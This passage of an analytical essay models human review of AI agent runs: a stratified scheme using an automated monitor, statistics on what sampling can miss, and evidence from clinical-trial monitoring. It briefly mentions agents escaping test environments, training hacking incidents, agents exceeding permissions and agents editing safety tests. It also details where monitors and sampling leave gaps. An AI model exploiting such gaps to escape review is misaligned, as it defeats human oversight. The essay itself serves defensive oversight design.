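Deming's formula counts the whole loss as avoided whenever an inspector finds a bad item. For AI runs, this is true only if the review comes before the harm or the laboratory can undo it. If a review prevents only a share v of the loss, the threshold becomes k1/(s × v × k2).

Suppose an agent has published instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, and finding the log a week later prevents only 1% of the loss. Even with perfect reviewers, the threshold is then 500 in a million, five times the prevalence in the running example, so under the rule, nobody should read any logs. Reading them may still be worthwhile if it leads the laboratory to stop similar runs. Reviewing the same runs before launch would be well worthwhile. People should therefore review, before launch, every run that could cause irreversible harm.

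Sampling plans before launch is a poor substitute for reviewing every high-risk run, because it stops only the high-risk runs that reviewers happen to select. If they check 500 randomly chosen plans out of 100,000 each week, 199 of every 200 high-risk runs still go ahead on average.

The exception is a fault that a whole campaign shares, such as a bad template. A reviewer who finds it in one plan can stop every run, provided the laboratory holds all the runs until the review is finished. Anthropic now asks outside testers for a check of this kind, in which they have the model try to escape the test environment under close human supervision before an evaluation that may involve thousands of runs.

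Anthropic also used review before launch for some of its own training. After the hacking incidents, it paused the higher-risk training environments for its unreleased models for several weeks while it built software to monitor those environments. By 31 August 2026 most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused until people could review them manually, and others until the software was improved. Anthropic did not say how many environments were still paused or how it decided which ones were high-risk.

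The company kept some environments paused, accepting a delay so that none of those would run unreviewed. It could instead have let all the environments restart and checked a sample. A model can attempt the same training environment many times, so one careful review may cover a large number of runs. Manual review can still fail, and Anthropic's reviewers had wrongly cleared some flawed environments earlier in the year.

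Approval before launch also works only to the extent that the agent follows the plan. A reviewer who approves an offline experiment has not assessed the risks of internet access, which an agent may be able to request halfway through the run. The laboratory should fix each run's permissions at approval and stop any run that tries to exceed them. Someone should also read the log afterwards, because an agent can do harm within its permissions.

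### A mixed scheme for 500 reviews

The laboratory in the running example can combine these methods by dividing its runs into three strata.

Reviewers check every run in the first class, a small group of dangerous runs. A run belongs in this class if it has unrestricted internet access, involves work on pathogens, uses a very large amount of computing power, or can edit a safety test. Software can check these criteria before launch using permissions, project registers and computing budgets. Reviewers read each run's plan, code and permissions before launch and its log afterwards, so 100 runs a week would take 200 reviews.

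The second stratum consists of runs that the automated monitor flags but that fall outside the dangerous class. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it contains about 5,000 runs, and reviewers read 200 of them. They use the remaining 100 reviews for a random sample of the other 94,900 runs.

The table shows what the laboratory could conclude with 95% confidence after a week in which reviewers found nothing.

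| Stratum | Runs | Reviews | Chance that reviewers read a given run | High-risk runs still possible, perfect reviewers | High-risk runs still possible, 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous class | 100 | 200 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Flagged runs | 5,000 | 200 | 4% | 73 | 92 |
| Everything else | 94,900 | 100 | 0.1% | 2,800 | 3,500 |

The figure of 1 in the top row comes from the review of plans alone. If two runs were high-risk and reviewers had an independent 20% chance of missing each plan, they would miss both 4% of the time. But a reviewer could easily miss both runs if they had the same misleading plan, so the laboratory should not rely on the 4% figure when runs are related.

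How well the scheme works depends on where the ten high-risk runs are. Suppose six are in the dangerous class, three among the flagged runs and one in the remainder. With perfect reviewers, the laboratory would stop all six before launch and have about a 12% chance of finding at least one of the other four. A plain random sample of 500 would find an average of 0.05 high-risk runs a week, and only after launch.

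If the laboratory has defined the class badly and all ten runs fall outside it, the 200 reviews inside it find none of them. The monitor would flag eight of the ten, and the reviewers would have a 28% chance of finding at least one, compared with 57% if all 500 reviews had gone to flagged runs. The scheme therefore depends on the laboratory knowing which permissions and subjects are dangerous.

### What each result would justify

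After a week in which reviewers find no problems among the dangerous runs, the laboratory can report that people checked every such run before it started and found no reason to stop it. If it has measured what share of problem runs the reviewers catch, it can also give an upper limit on how many they may have missed. It cannot extend the result to other runs, because it selected the dangerous ones for being unusual.

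A clean sample of flagged runs is weaker evidence, since dozens of high-risk runs could remain among the 4,800 that nobody read. If one of the 200 sampled runs is high-risk, the best estimate for all the flagged runs is 25, but the true number could be from one to about 140. The laboratory should search the remaining flagged runs for similar behaviour before it trusts any estimate.

If a random sample of the remaining runs contains no high-risk runs, it shows only that such runs make up less than about 3% of that stratum. Finding even one, however, would be strong evidence that the monitor or the definition of the dangerous class has a serious gap, because reviewers have about a 0.1% chance of finding a high-risk run if the stratum contains one and a 41% chance if it contains 500. The laboratory should then restrict its agents while it looks for the cause.

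This sample is more useful as a check on the boundaries between strata. It serves as an elusion test of the monitor, and reviewers can also check whether each run belonged in the dangerous class. Misclassified runs can be far more common than harmful ones, so a small sample can reveal a classification error before it leads to harm. Suppose a software error hides the internet access of 1% of these runs, or about 950 a week. A weekly sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and three weeks of samples have a 95% chance.

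### Keeping the dangerous class small

Full review works only while reviewers can keep up. With two reviews per run, a dangerous class of 250 runs would use all 500 reviews. If the class grows, the laboratory should delay runs or hire more reviewers. If it samples the dangerous runs instead, even after a long clean record, it gives up the guarantee that somebody has checked each one.

The laboratory also has to define the class of runs that get full review carefully. If most agents need the internet to download software, including every connected run would put most runs in the class. Engineers could instead let ordinary runs reach only an approved list of sites and reserve full review for those with open access. This would shrink the class by making the other runs less dangerous. Raising the threshold for "very large compute" would also shrink the class, but the excluded runs would be as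 dangerous as before.

Deming's rule can also show where extra reviewers would help most. With six high-risk runs in the dangerous class, three among the flagged runs and one among the rest, the average loss at stake is $600,000 per dangerous run, $6,000 per flagged run and about $105 per remaining run. All three exceed the $50 cost of a review, so under the rule the laboratory should still read everything, and the only reason to sample is that it has too few reviewers. The next reviewers it hires should read flagged runs, and it would need 96 more reviewers to read every run. Reviewing a flagged run would save less than $6,000 on average if the harm is irreversible by the time anyone reads the log. For the worst flags, the monitor should pause the run until a person has looked at it.

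### Evidence from clinical trials

No published study has compared a mixed scheme like this with uniform review of AI runs. The best comparative evidence on selective checking comes from clinical trials. A trial's sponsor, the organisation responsible for it, sends monitors to hospitals to confirm that patients consented and were eligible, and that the trial's data match their medical records. Chêne and Journot (2006) put monitoring at 20–40% of the cost of research, so sponsors have a strong reason to check less.

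The German-led ADAMON study tested whether monitors of clinical trials can safely check only some of the data (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*). It randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to one of two approaches. At some sites, monitors checked all the data for every patient. At the others, they confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but checked other key data for only a fraction of patients, which was at least 20%, or at least 50% at sites with noticeable problems in medium-risk trials. In low-risk trials, a single visit per site was usually enough.

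Independent auditors, who did not know which approach a site had received, then examined the files of 1,618 patients at 156 sites. They found that 64% of patients under extensive monitoring had at least one major problem that monitoring had not corrected, compared with 59% under the risk-adapted approach. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, Brosteanu and colleagues found almost no difference between the two approaches. Extensive monitoring could have lowered the share of patients with a major problem by at most 8.2 percentage points, although monitors spent 2.7 times as long on site as under the risk-adapted approach.

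One detailed result, on serious adverse events such as a patient's unplanned hospital admission, is less reassuring. Auditors found 290 that sites had reported late or not at all. Under extensive monitoring, 18% of these events had never been reported, compared with 31% under risk-adapted monitoring. Monitors who visited more often apparently got sites to file some missing reports, even if late. The study's main measure counted late and missing reports alike, so it could not show this difference.

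### A less certain result from France

The French OPTIMON study addressed the same question, with a less favourable result. *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency* (Klatte, 2022) summarises its results from 68 sites and 759 participants in 22 studies. Major problems remained for 40% of participants under risk-adapted monitoring and 34% under full monitoring. The investigators had set 11% in advance as the largest acceptable difference, but their data were compatible with one as large as 22%, so they could not show that risk-adapted monitoring stayed within the limit. Full monitoring cost 2.7 to 3.4 times as much.

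The extra problems mostly concerned eligibility, with major errors for 12% of participants under risk-adapted monitoring and 6% under full monitoring. Consent errors were less common under risk-adapted monitoring, affecting 7% of participants against 10%. Staff using that approach checked consent forms remotely, including before patients joined a study. This suggests that a single inexpensive, early check on every participant can achieve more than a later visit.

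The Cochrane systematic review *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* combined the two studies and found almost identical shares of participants with major problems in both monitoring groups. There was still considerable uncertainty, and the share under risk-adapted monitoring could be up to a third higher. Cochrane concluded with moderate certainty that risk-adapted monitoring is no worse.

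Selective checking can also move work elsewhere. In another study that Klatte describes, checking only key data saved €5,841 in monitoring costs, but data managers then had to resolve more inconsistencies, at an extra cost of €8,922. Similarly, if a laboratory reads fewer logs, its researchers may spend more time tracing the causes of strange results.

### Do warning signs find the worst sites?

Sponsors can also use warning signs to choose which sites to visit, much as a laboratory uses a monitor's flags. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) tested this in the TEMPER study of three large British cancer trials, reported in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*. Their warning signs, or triggers, included missing forms, slow answers to queries, departures from the trial's rules and staff members' general concerns. For each of 42 visits to sites with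 high trigger scores, they also visited a similar site with a low score.

The triggers barely distinguished the two groups. Monitors found at least one new major or critical problem on 88% of triggered visits and 81% of untriggered ones. Many of these problems concerned renewed consent, which sites had to obtain when information about side effects changed. A review committee that did not know which visits were triggered had recommended a second analysis that left out the renewed consent problems, and this showed a clearer difference, 86% against 60%. Monitors found critical problems on 36% of triggered visits and 19% of untriggered ones, but with so few visits this difference could be due to chance.

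Only three triggers, including general concern, had even modest predictive value. High recruitment, a common reason to visit a site, had no clear predictive value. Monitors knew which visits were triggered, and knowing this may have influenced what they found, although the committee graded the problems without this information.

Better triggers may exist. Klatte describes a study by Knott and colleagues in which monitors found major problems at 11 of 12 sites picked out by statistical analysis of a trial's central database, but at only two of nine comparison sites chosen by regional staff. The study was very small, and Cochrane rated the combined evidence for triggered visits as low certainty.

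TEMPER could measure how weak its triggers were only because monitors also visited sites that the triggers had not flagged. A laboratory that reads only flagged logs cannot make the same comparison.

### Rules that allow selective checks

Drug regulators now encourage trial sponsors to base the type and amount of monitoring on the risks they identify. ICH, the body through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, sets out this approach in E6(R3), its latest guideline on good clinical practice. Under the guideline, monitors may check trial data against medical records by sampling, and may need to change the sample size if earlier checks reveal problems. Sponsors should also set acceptable ranges in advance for important risks where relevant, and investigate if a trial goes outside them.

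According to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*, the main parts of the guideline took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025, and an annex on less traditional trials will follow on 15 January 2027. The US Food and Drug Administration published the main parts as final guidance in September 2025, but its notice in the Federal Register (2025) states that they are not binding. In the United Kingdom, the government's guidance *Clinical trials for medicines* explains how amended regulations, which took full effect on 28 April 2026, implement the same principles.

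### What does not carry over to AI runs

The trials support lighter checks only where the risk is low or moderate. ADAMON excluded the highest-risk trials because its risk-adapted plan for them was almost as intensive as full monitoring, and OPTIMON also left out its top risk level. Neither study provides evidence for sampling a laboratory's dangerous runs instead of reviewing them all.

The faults in ADAMON were also much more common. Its auditors found major problems in 18% to 99% of patients, depending on the trial, while high-risk runs make up 0.01% of the running example. A study that cannot rule out a difference of eight percentage points provides no evidence about faults that rare. Most of the problems concerned paperwork, missed measurements or badly timed treatment. Such problems tend to recur, so monitors can notice a pattern from a few patients. A laboratory can expect to notice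 coding errors from a few runs in the same way, but not an agent that behaves normally until it does something catastrophic.

Clinical trials also have protections that AI experiments may lack. An ethics committee reviews each trial before it starts, and doctors see the patients while it is under way. These safeguards remained in place when monitors in ADAMON checked less. A laboratory that replaced full review with sampling might remove the only point at which a person looks at a run. Hospital staff also work slowly enough that a bad practice at one site affects a limited number of patients before the next monitoring visit, whereas an agent could repeat a mistake thousands of times in a day.

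A laboratory could run its own version of ADAMON for ordinary faults, randomly assigning campaigns to intensive or risk-based review. Separate reviewers would then read a sample of runs from both groups without knowing which group each run came from. They would need about 1,140 runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in uncorrected coding errors from 2% to 4%, and more if runs from the same campaign tend to share errors. Reading those logs would take the ten reviewers less than five weeks. But to detect a doubling of high-risk runs from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, they would need about 235,000 runs per group, which would take them 18 years to read.
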